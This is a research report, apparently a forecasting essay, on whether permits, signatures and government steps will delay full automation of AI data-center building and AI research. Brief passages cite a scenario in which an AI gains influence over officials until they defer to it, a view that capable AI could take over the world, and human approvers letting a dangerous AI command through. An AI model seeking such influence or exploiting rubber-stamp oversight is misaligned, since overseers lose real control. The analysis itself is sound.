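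| A vice-president checks and certifies the air-permit application | Counts against | Counts against | Ignored |
| An engineer reviews and seals the drawings | Counts against | Counts against | The seal is ignored, but the review should count |
| The county board votes on rezoning | Counts against | Counts against, unless the rule covers only the company's side | Ignored |
| Workers construct the buildings | Counts against | Counts against | Counts against |

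As the last row shows, a project of this size still needs thousands of construction workers, so it would not count as fully automated under any of the rules. Signatures will determine whether AI production counts as fully automated only once machines can do the building work. They could be decisive much earlier for AI research, which needs far less physical labor.

The county's vote differs from the other human acts because the board doesn't work for the company. A shop with no staff would still be automated if its customers were people. When judging a claim of full automation, it seems fairest to exclude outsiders' decisions but include the company's efforts to persuade them. If a human lobbyist spends six months persuading the board, the company has not automated that part of the project.

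Cotra's 25% test for AI research comes close to the third rule, because it leaves the leading company's lawyers, officers and lobbyists in place. The company could pass while people still signed every lease, permit application and chip order. Slow permits might make the test easier to pass. If the company is waiting for the same delayed data center with or without its researchers, dismissing them may slow its progress less.

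Her thresholds for a whole sector seem stricter, since they involve removing everyone. But when she applies them to AI research in Planned Obsolescence, she imagines preventing people from doing "any AI research or engineering work", which again would not remove the signatories. She also points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems as soon as they could barely manage it, so outsiders might not notice when the systems had passed a threshold.

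For AI production, she uses a physical standard. She thinks supremacy there would make people worse than useless for any physical goal that could be explained to an alien, who could then judge whether it had been achieved. An alien could confirm that a gigawatt of power was reaching the site, but it could not tell by looking whether the company owned the land, because ownership exists only as long as other people recognize it. By this standard, xAI's turbines in Memphis would have counted from the day they started, whether or not they had a permit.

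AI systems could therefore reach production supremacy while a company still legally needed a county's approval to build. Cotra thinks such systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to, so a missing permit would stop only those that respected the law. Her standard is a sensible measure of capability, but a forecast based on it doesn't predict when permits will stop causing delays.

### Wording for a forecast question

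The main answer to the model question below follows the second rule, with the answers under the other two rules given alongside it. Signatures count as human work unless the evidence shows otherwise, because the company holds the records. Any signature that legally requires a check also counts as human work, so that a company can't reach "Yes" by robo-signing.

Will AI systems fully automate the development of a new US data center of at least one gigawatt before January 1, 2035? The answer is Yes if such a site starts running AI models before that date and no person working for the developer or its contractors did any of the work, from choosing the site to completing construction, except for nominal signatures. A signature is nominal if a signer who read nothing would have produced the same documents on the same dates, but never if the law requires the signer to check the contents. Decisions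 by governments, courts, utilities, landowners and equipment suppliers do not count as the developer's work, but negotiating with them, lobbying them and appearing before them do. Three independent judges will examine what the signers saw, how long they took, what they refused or changed, and how many known errors they caught. A signature counts as human work unless the records show that it was nominal. The judges will also publish the answer under two other rules. One counts every signature by a person as human work, including those of outsiders. The other ignores signing, certifying, sealing and notarizing, but still counts any review that came before them. If the law changes to let an AI system sign a document itself, its signature is not a human act.

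## How much delay the human steps cause

The time a project would still take if AI instantly did everything it could is a better measure of the delay from human steps than the number of those steps. The steps vary widely in length, since a director can sign a contract in a minute, while a grid study can take two years.

### Amdahl's law and the critical path

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the rest of the job allows. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula that bears his name works for building projects too:

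*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *S* is how many times faster the whole project becomes, *p* is the share of the elapsed time that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes that share. Suppose AI can do a third of a project ten times faster. The other two thirds take as long as before, so the project takes 70% of its original time and *S* is about 1.43. Even if AI made that third instant, *S* would reach only 1.5.

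The formula assumes that the parts of the job follow one another. Many steps in building a data center overlap, so *p* has to be a share of the critical path (the longest chain of dependent steps), not of all the steps added together. If the rezoning takes ten months and the grid connection, done at the same time, takes nearly five years, finishing the rezoning seven months early doesn't make the data center open any sooner. Once AI has shortened the longest chain, a different one may become the critical path.

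### A timeline for the example site

The table below assumes the one-gigawatt site is in PJM's region and divides each step's duration, in months, into document work, waiting and physical work. Document work includes drafting, calculation and checking, whether the company, the utility or an official does it. Waiting covers notice periods, hearings and the time allowed for other parties to decide. Physical work is manufacturing and construction.

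| Step | Document work | Waiting | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load request and proof of site control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grid studies | 18 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Service agreement | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lines and substations | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Power chain | 19 | 8 | 30 | 57 |
| Rezoning | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Building permits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Construction | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Site chain | 10 | 3 | 24 | 37 |
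| Air permit, during construction | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Chip contract and delivery, during construction | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The power and site chains start on the same day, and neither has to wait for the other. The company already has an option to buy the land.
- The 30 months for lines and substations is roughly the average wait for a large transformer in mid-2025. The utility gets any state approval and builds everything else in the meantime.
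- Construction takes 24 months. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of an ordinary data center, and the sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt.
- Chips take a year to arrive, as in IREN's plan. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a large purchase at about half a year, but either figure fits within the construction period.
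- The split of the grid studies into 18 months of work and 6 of waiting is a guess, based on PJM's rules for power plants, which allot most of the time to the studies themselves.
- Nobody refuses a permit, sues or declares a moratorium, and the chips need no export license because they stay in the United States.

As things stand, the full gigawatt gets grid power after 57 months, because the power chain is 20 months longer than the site chain. The national average wait for power is somewhat shorter, at four years, according to Lovely, who cites the property company JLL. The first buildings could start earlier on their own generators.

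Document work makes up 19 of the 57 months on the critical path, so *p* is one third. If all of it became instant, the project would take 38 months, and *S* would be 1.5. Removing every waiting period as well would leave 30 months of physical work on the grid and raise *S* to 1.9. On these assumptions, waiting for people to decide accounts for only eight months, or 14% of the original time.

The next table changes one assumption at a time to find which ones drive the result.

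| Changed assumption | As it stands | Document work instant | Waiting removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 38 | 30 |
| Only the company uses AI | 57 | 56 | 48 |
| Only 6 of the 24 study months are document work | 57 | 50 | 30 |
| Studies take 3 months, as in SPP, with 1 of them waiting | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Rezoning takes 24 months, and the extra time is all waiting | 57 | 41 | 30 |
| Lines and substations take 12 months | 39 | 27 | 24 |
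| Lines and substations take 60 months | 87 | 68 | 60 |

The time needed to build lines and substations has the largest effect on the total. If that construction takes 12 months, the total without AI is 39 months; if it takes 60, the total is 87. The utility and grid operator do 18 of the 19 months of document work on the critical path, so the time AI saves depends mostly on whether they use it. If only the developer used AI, even a perfect system would save just one month.

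Changing the rules could shorten the delay as much as better technology could. A site with SPP's 90-day studies and no further help from AI would take 37 months, slightly less than a site in PJM's region would take if its document work were instant.

Even a two-year rezoning causes no delay at first, because it finishes long before the power arrives. But if AI makes the document work instant, the site chain takes longer than the power chain, at 41 months against 38, so faster AI can make a county's decision matter more.

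### Delay and volume

A long wait for each project doesn't by itself limit how much computing power opens each year, because many projects can wait at the same time. Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the relationship:

number waiting = arrival rate × average waiting time

Over the long run, if projects leave the queue as fast as they join it, the average capacity in progress equals the capacity started each year multiplied by the number of years each project takes. Suppose developers start 10 gigawatts of data centers a year and each takes 57 months, or 4.75 years. Then 47.5 gigawatts are in progress at any time, and 10 gigawatts open each year. If the process took two years longer, openings would stop for two years and then resume at 10 gigawatts a year, with 67.5 gigawatts in progress.

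A longer wait has a larger effect on new capacity when the industry is growing. If developers doubled the capacity they started every year, adding two years to the process would mean that the sites opening today were started when the industry was a quarter of the size. The capacity opening each year would still double, but it would be a quarter of what it would have been without the extra delay.

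Developers can avoid some of the delay by starting earlier. Epoch AI notes that they can begin permitting before they have funding. A company could hold several rezoned sites and decide later which ones to fill with chips, which make up most of a data center's cost. Holding grid capacity is harder because tariffs such as AEP Ohio's charge for most of the agreed power even if the customer doesn't use it.

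Capacity has grown quickly despite the waits. Epoch AI projects that the largest site's computing capacity will increase almost fivefold between May 2026 and January 2028. In July, Walton (2026) reported that CenterPoint, a utility in Houston, expected its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029, largely because of data centers going through Texas's new connection process (*CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

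Longer waits can still slow growth if investors want to see the results of one project before they pay for a much larger one. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. If OpenAI's computing hardware kept growing by 2.2 times a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer waits, it would reach that value around 2035.

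Investors have so far been less patient than this argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money goes to renting capacity that other companies began building years ago, so the effect of longer waits may not have appeared yet.

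### Cheap applications and longer queues

AI could lengthen the wait for permits by making applications easier to prepare. For example, if a state agency can decide ten air permits a month and has 60 applications pending, a new applicant waits six months. If AI then raises the number of new applications to 15 a month, the backlog grows by five a month. After a year, 120 applications are pending and a new applicant waits twelve months. The applications may also be better written, but that shortens the wait only if it helps officials decide faster.

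Waits also grow before an office reaches its limit, because applications don't arrive evenly. If one official needs a week, on average, for each application, a standard model with random arrivals and review times gives an average wait of *u*/(1 − *u*) weeks before the review starts, where *u* is the share of the official's time in use. The wait is four weeks at 80% and 19 weeks at 95%, so 19% more applications make the wait almost five times as long.

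Each developer has a good reason to add applications to the queue. If four counties each have a 50% chance of approving a data center and decide independently, a developer that applies in all four has a 94% chance of at least one approval. AI makes the three extra applications almost free for the developer, but the counties have to review four projects for every one that gets built.

Connection queues can grow quickly when a request costs little compared with what the developer hopes to gain, as has happened in Texas. In June 2026, developers were asking to connect 438 gigawatts of large loads to the main Texas grid, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August the estimate was 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Even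 at 20 gigawatts a year, which would be fast for a grid with a peak demand of about 85 gigawatts, clearing that queue would take almost 24 years, so most of the requests will have to drop out.

Developers had reasons to file extra requests long before AI could write them, so the growth in requests doesn't measure AI's effect. It does show that a flood of requests can do harm. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026) reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, disavowed its own demand forecasts because of the influx.

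On August 3 Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. Projects that don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT delayed its review of the first batch of projects and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Serious developers therefore faced a pause of about four months, half the total waiting time on the example site's critical path, while the state looked for speculative ones.

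Officials, too, can use AI to process applications faster. If the agency with 120 pending air permits doubled its pace to 20 a month, it would clear the backlog in two years, even with 15 new applications arriving each month. Deposits and fees reduce the number of applications, as they appear to have done in Ohio.

### AI progress while new computing power is late

Existing data centers keep running when a new one is late. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, so one missing gigawatt is around 3% of that total. A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI thinks leading companies could keep increasing the computing power used in training fivefold each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total computing power.

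Developers might also spread a training run across several places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run at sites near 23 existing gas plants, linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber, and judges it technically feasible. No single county could stop such a project, but the developer would need approvals in many more places.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a company's existing chips would become about 3.4 times as productive in training during the eight months that the example site spends waiting for people. But researchers achieved that pace while their supply of chips was growing quickly.

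Progress might be much faster once AI systems do all the research. Better software would then provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on a quantity called *r*, roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers.

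Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. The example site needs 30 months even without any document work or waiting. If the estimates held, the sharpest part of the acceleration would be over before a data center started at the same time could contribute to it.

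Two of the three estimates have 90% ranges that extend below 1. The estimates also may not hold with a fixed supply of chips, because all three come from years when computing power was growing, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) corrects for this by lowering its initial estimate of *r* from about 1 to 4 to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware. It gives a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating under those conditions.

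The main uncertainty is how much computing power researchers need to test new ideas. Chan and colleagues report that if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain the acceleration. If small experiments predict what will work at large scale, a shortage of chips matters much less. But some methods work only in large models, so small experiments will miss them.

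Many AI researchers expect computing power to be a constraint. It came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the 25 interviews with researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading companies considered what would happen if each employee had 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labor would make progress only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still need chips and time. In this scenario, computing power kept growing at its recent rate, so their guesses would presumably have been lower with no new data centers.

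Existing hardware could support a lot of progress even if that progress doesn't keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson expect that such a "fizzle" might still produce roughly a year's worth of progress at today's overall rate, which includes gains from new hardware. A permit delay of a few months would then have little effect at first, but more later, when the easiest software improvements had run out and researchers needed new chips.

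Some research steps must also happen in sequence, and extra chips can't always shorten them. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay a software acceleration but not prevent it, because better methods could make each run shorter. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before it, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

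Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is less sure that automated researchers could keep speeding up. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but each experiment still includes calculations that depend on earlier ones. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. Trammell describes three possibilities:

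1. Methods for dividing up research improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, and the usual forecasts of acceleration stand.
2. Those methods improve more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology itself, and progress accelerates more slowly.
3. They improve only fast enough for steady growth, and automation gives a higher growth rate that doesn't keep rising.

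Nobody has measured which of these applies to AI. If only so much research can be done in parallel, a company may already have more chips than its researchers can use at once. A late permit for another data center would then do little to slow its research, though it would still reduce the number of customers the company could serve.

### When permits would be the binding limit

Permits would set the pace of AI progress only if they were on the critical path, developers could not make up the time by applying early or building elsewhere, and progress depended on the new computing power.

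Permits do not delay most large sites that rely on the grid today, because transformers, lines and the utility's studies take longer. They are more likely to cause delay where a company brings its own power and builds fast. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, according to Epoch AI, and its air permit for 15 turbines later took about six months. A developer that built as fast but waited for such a permit before starting its turbines would have finished the buildings before it could power them.

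A refusal by one county matters little if the developer can get approval somewhere else with land and power. Epoch AI notes that companies have been choosing states such as Texas partly because those states have less red tape. A statewide pause is harder to avoid because it stops every application in the state, including any extra ones a developer has filed as backups. At an overseas site with the same timeline, a 90-day export license review would fit easily within the construction period, but a denial would leave the buildings without American chips.

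Human decisions will take up a larger share of the timeline if physical work gets faster. Suppose robots and new factories could produce grid equipment and buildings ten times as fast, and all document work were instant. The example site would need three months of physical work on the power chain and eight months of waiting, or 11 months in total. Even if the physical work took no time at all, the project would be only about seven times as fast as it is now unless someone shortened the waiting. Those eight months come from the study process and the time allowed for negotiating an agreement, which PJM could shorten with federal approval.

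## Whether governments would keep, waive or tighten these steps

The example site's eight months of waiting come from grid procedures and contract rules, which people could change to make the wait shorter or longer. So a claim that permits and signatures will limit automation, no matter how capable AI is, is also a forecast about governments. Some forecasters expect institutions to stay about as slow as they are now. Others expect governments to ease these requirements because of rivalry between countries, or to use permits and licenses to hold AI back deliberately.

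### Institutions stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, makes the fullest case for continued slowness. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the much longer process of organizations changing how they work. Factories gained little productivity from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". Regulations, such as the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) supervision of medical devices, enforce some of the speed limits they describe.

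A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, blames slow American policymaking on decades of accumulated "veto points and creeping proceduralism". A veto point is any stage where someone can stop a proposal. The example site has several, including the county board's vote and the state's air permit.

The argument is mainly about how fast hospitals, firms and agencies adopt AI, so it applies only partly to data centers. A hospital can decline to use a tool it distrusts, but a data center developer already wants to build and needs other people's consent. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months under the existing rules, which is hard to reconcile with a limit measured in decades. The argument fits governments' own use of software better, since they were slow to adopt free solar-permitting software.

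Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that AI able to replace most human labor could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and considers regulation as an objection. They concede that AI's need for large computing facilities makes it easier to regulate. But they expect countries that see AI as a matter of national security to coordinate badly, and they think the money at stake would give everyone a reason to repeal or evade the rules. Enforcement also gets harder as software improves. They cite an estimate that efficiency in computer vision doubles every nine months. At that pace, the same performance would take only a tenth of the computing power after about two and a half years.

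Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, though they accept that it could delay it. Their historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers carried out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up. The example fits chips, which people do smuggle, better than data centers, because nobody could build a one-gigawatt data center without the county board noticing.

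They also calculate how much a few remaining human tasks would hold back output. If people still have to do a share *f* of all tasks and machines do the rest almost without limit, output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number that is further below zero the harder it is to substitute one task for another. With a tenth of tasks left to people and *ρ* at −1, output rises 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others, and it fits permits poorly. It assumes that everyone whose work has been automated moves to the remaining tasks, so that each gets ten times as much labor. Ten times as many engineers might clear a backlog of air permits, but ten times as many board members wouldn't shorten a notice period. A legal step that nobody can avoid could therefore hold back output more than the formula implies.

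### Competition clears the way

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes governments removing bureaucratic obstacles. Superhuman AI arrives in late 2027. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, create special economic zones where an AI system plans the factories and "red tape is waived". By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Ordinary law still applies outside the zones, and new medicines still go through the FDA at a pace described as "excruciatingly slow".

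In the same scenario, the White House draws up plans to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to the leading developer. It would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. The transfer would raise the developer's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50% without requiring a building permit.

A scenario shows only how events could fit together. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also disputes the claim about speed limits. The US government has tried several milder measures since 2025, and their results are better evidence.

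President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025. It told agencies to offer loans, grants and tax incentives and to use their existing powers to speed up permits, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*. Data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of new load qualify, according to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The example site would qualify because it would add ten times that load.

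Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* warned that many parts of the order would require changes to existing regulations, a long process likely to end up in court. In one modest change that has gone through, the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to the projects named in one of its standard wetlands permits, which still covers only half an acre.

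Federal officials can move much faster when they choose to. In April 2025 the Interior Department, relying on a national energy emergency the president had declared, set a 14-day limit for environmental assessments of energy and mining projects. Congress had allowed a year. The next month the department approved a uranium mine in Utah on the 14-day timetable. But the example site is on private land and may need no federal review, and the 14-day limit does not bind a county board or a state utility commission.

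**Federal land.** In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers and aimed to have some running by the end of 2027. Progress has been uneven since.

- At Paducah, Kentucky, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield in July 2026 to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus. State regulators must still approve the power agreement, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031 (ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026)).
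- At Savannah River, South Carolina, the department had only reached the stage of choosing a company to negotiate a lease with by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
- At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it asked for proposals in October 2025 and later turned down the ones it received, to concentrate on leases in Ohio and Kentucky. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, adds that the two surrounding counties have adopted two-year moratoria, although these do not apply in the city.

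The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, has leased the campus to OpenAI for 20 years, with about 8 gigawatts of contracted capacity due in phases from 2028 to 2032. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from satellite images that workers had cleared land for the first two buildings by early November but had laid no foundations. In its filing, SB Energy describes the gas plants meant to power the site as "not yet financed or constructed".

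Federal sponsorship has not removed the state and local steps at Portsmouth. Ohio's power siting board was due to hold hearings on the first gas plant in December 2026 and January 2027. Salley (2026) reports in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that the state's environmental agency has new applications to review and that the plans extend onto private land around the old plant. On November 18, Pike County (2026) was still asking the public to comment on a proposed tax deal. SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings, and in return each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years.

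A first phase in 2028 would come within three years of the project's announcement in March 2026, well ahead of the example site's 57 months. If the campus meets that date, the available power will probably have helped more than the land. The old plant used a huge amount of electricity, and its closure left spare room on the transmission lines. Getting control of the site takes only about a month in the example timeline, so free access to federal land would by itself save the company very little time.

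**Emergency powers over electricity.** Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency. In May 2025 the secretary, Chris Wright, used it to stop a coal plant of about 1,400 megawatts in Michigan from closing on schedule, and he later renewed the order. That kept more power available than the example site would use. But keeping an old plant open doesn't build the line that a new data center needs. FERC's June 2026 orders address that problem more directly, but grid operators have not yet put most of their responses into effect.

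A developer could also look abroad for a government that can approve everything at once. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. The US Commerce Department did not authorize chips for G42, the Emirati company building the campus, until November 2025, when it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those would draw about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's planned power. Building abroad avoided a county vote but required a US export license, so the US government could still limit the project's supply of chips.

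By late 2026, the federal government had sped up some of its own decisions and found land and customers for several very large projects. It had done much less to speed up state and county decisions. Competition between countries would have to become much more frightening before Congress overrode local zoning nationwide, though the US Constitution would probably allow it to do so for projects clearly linked to interstate commerce or defense.

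### Governments use the steps as brakes

A permit requirement also gives a government a point at which it can stop a project. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. It would halt the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The halt would last until Congress passed a broad AI safety law that expressly ended it. Inaction by Congress, which now lets developers keep building, would then keep the halt in place.

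The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, mainly targets AI systems rather than the buildings that house them. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might cover some current models.

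In November, Reason magazine reported that Casar considered a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. It would put a legal limit on automating AI research, which currently needs no permit. It would also be harder to police than a construction ban, because inspectors can see a building site from the air but would need access to a company's computers to learn whether an AI system was designing its successor.

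Licenses with safety conditions fall between a ban and the present system. Erdil and Besiroglu mention limits on training runs above about 10^27 calculations, ten times the size of the recent run described at the start of this report, and think governments could enforce them for some time. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the moratorium bill would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI's dangers, including existential risks.

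The AI Futures Project, which imagined governments waiving red tape, recommends a much stricter arrangement. In its July 2026 post *Introducing Plan A*, it proposes that the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, establish where all existing chips are, and place them in data centers that both countries could audit. The project considers the supply easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. A government that wants to restrain AI would therefore do better to attach conditions to chips than to building permits, which thousands of local governments issue.

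Critics can answer that developers would move abroad. A construction ban in the United States would make sites in the Gulf or Asia more attractive, and China could continue with its own chips. The bill's export clause partly addresses this, since most developers outside China still want American chip designs. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown if others joined. That condition is hard to meet because neither man can make the others agree.

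A ban on new sites also leaves existing ones running, and better software gets more out of them. If the ban covered only new projects, companies could keep improving the sites they had, but a ban that counted replacing old chips in existing buildings as "upgrading" would soon limit them.

The best-documented weakness of chip export controls is enforcement, since many restricted Nvidia chips seem to have reached China. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these controls as a fairly modest intervention, but argue that they cannot keep dangerous capabilities from the public when freely available models trail the best ones by a few months. They think a government that kept trying would need increasingly intrusive powers, eventually including control over what researchers may publish. Their argument is strongest against controls meant to last indefinitely. An imperfect control could still help a country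 that wanted six months to finish testing a model.

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a leading figure on the populist right, both oppose data centers, so support for restricting them does not follow the usual party lines. The restrictions that worked in 2026 were mostly local and had little to do with AI safety. A restriction that voters adopted because of their electricity bills might disappear once a developer paid for new power lines, however dangerous its AI was.

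### What capable AI changes in politics

A legal step lasts only while legislators and officials support it, and AI could influence them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in laboratory tests of persuasion usually have little at stake, such as whether to give a £20 bonus to charity. A board member who approves an unpopular data center has more at stake, because they may lose an election.

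A 2025 study in Science suggests another limit. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults, and found that methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer appears before the same officials repeatedly, so it could lose later approvals if it makes false claims. In November 2026, the industry lost nearly every local vote even though developers could already use capable AI in their campaigns.

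*AI 2027* says its scenario would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, the AI gains influence by giving officials better and faster advice than anyone else can, until they "almost always accept its recommendations". This is more plausible than mass persuasion because each official has an immediate reason to use the advice. It also needs no change in the law, since officials continue to sign.

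Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They expect that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, either the person will start approving actions without scrutiny or the company will lose out to a less careful rival. The Claude Code experiment, in which most testers let a dangerous command through, fits that prediction. Even if a legislature kept every signature requirement, it could lose most of the judgment it wanted from the signers.

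AI will also make laws quicker to write. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. But drafting rarely delays a contested rule. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, wait for comments, answer the important ones and then defend the result in court. AI could greatly shorten the agency's part of this process, which would help an administration loosen permits as much as tighten them.

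Opponents of a project can use AI too. Objector, a British service that appeared in 2025, uses it to find grounds for opposing a planning application and to draft the objection. Residents who could not afford a planning lawyer can now file detailed objections, and officials may need longer to answer them.

The pressure on officials to defer may come mostly from speed. When an applicant takes three weeks to answer a question, the official has three weeks to think and a good explanation for the delay. If the applicant's AI answers within the hour, the official has neither. Some officials will then approve sooner than they would like, while others will refuse openly or ask their legislature for a minimum review period.

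### Telling legal limits from limits of capability

Two thought experiments help to separate the legal and practical causes of a delay. One is to imagine that the legislature repeals the rule while AI stays as it is, and the other is to imagine that AI becomes as capable as possible while the rule stays. Delaware's requirement for a human director would end with repeal but remain however capable AI became, so it is purely a legal limit. Repeal would not end a shortage of electrical transformers, but robots and better factories might. The engineer's seal on structural drawings is partly a legal limit and partly a practical one, because without the rule a developer would still want a reliable person or system to check the beams.

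AI capabilities and factory output tend to follow trends that a forecaster can extend, at least for a while, but governments can change rules in a day and in either direction, as they did for Nvidia's H20 chip and for data-center permits in Texas. A forecast is therefore probably too confident if it assumes that permit times will stay the same or that they will fall as AI improves.

The table lists events over the next few years that would help to decide between the three expectations.

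| Expectation | Events that would support it | Events that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions stay slow | Approval times barely change where both applicants and officials use capable AI | Agencies cut total approval times by more than half without new laws |
| Competition clears the way | Congress lets federal approval override local zoning; Portsmouth opens its first phase in 2028 | Projects on federal land keep waiting for state and county decisions |
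| Governments apply the brakes | A law makes grid connections or chip licenses depend on AI safety tests; moratoria continue after power prices fall | Moratoria expire once developers pay for grid upgrades; the federal bills never get a vote |

Governments could waive some steps while keeping or tightening others, because different governments control different steps. The federal government might speed up chip and power deliveries to a favored site while a neighboring county votes to keep data centers out. Developers would then build where federal and local governments agreed, and the national pace of construction would depend on how many of those places had enough power.
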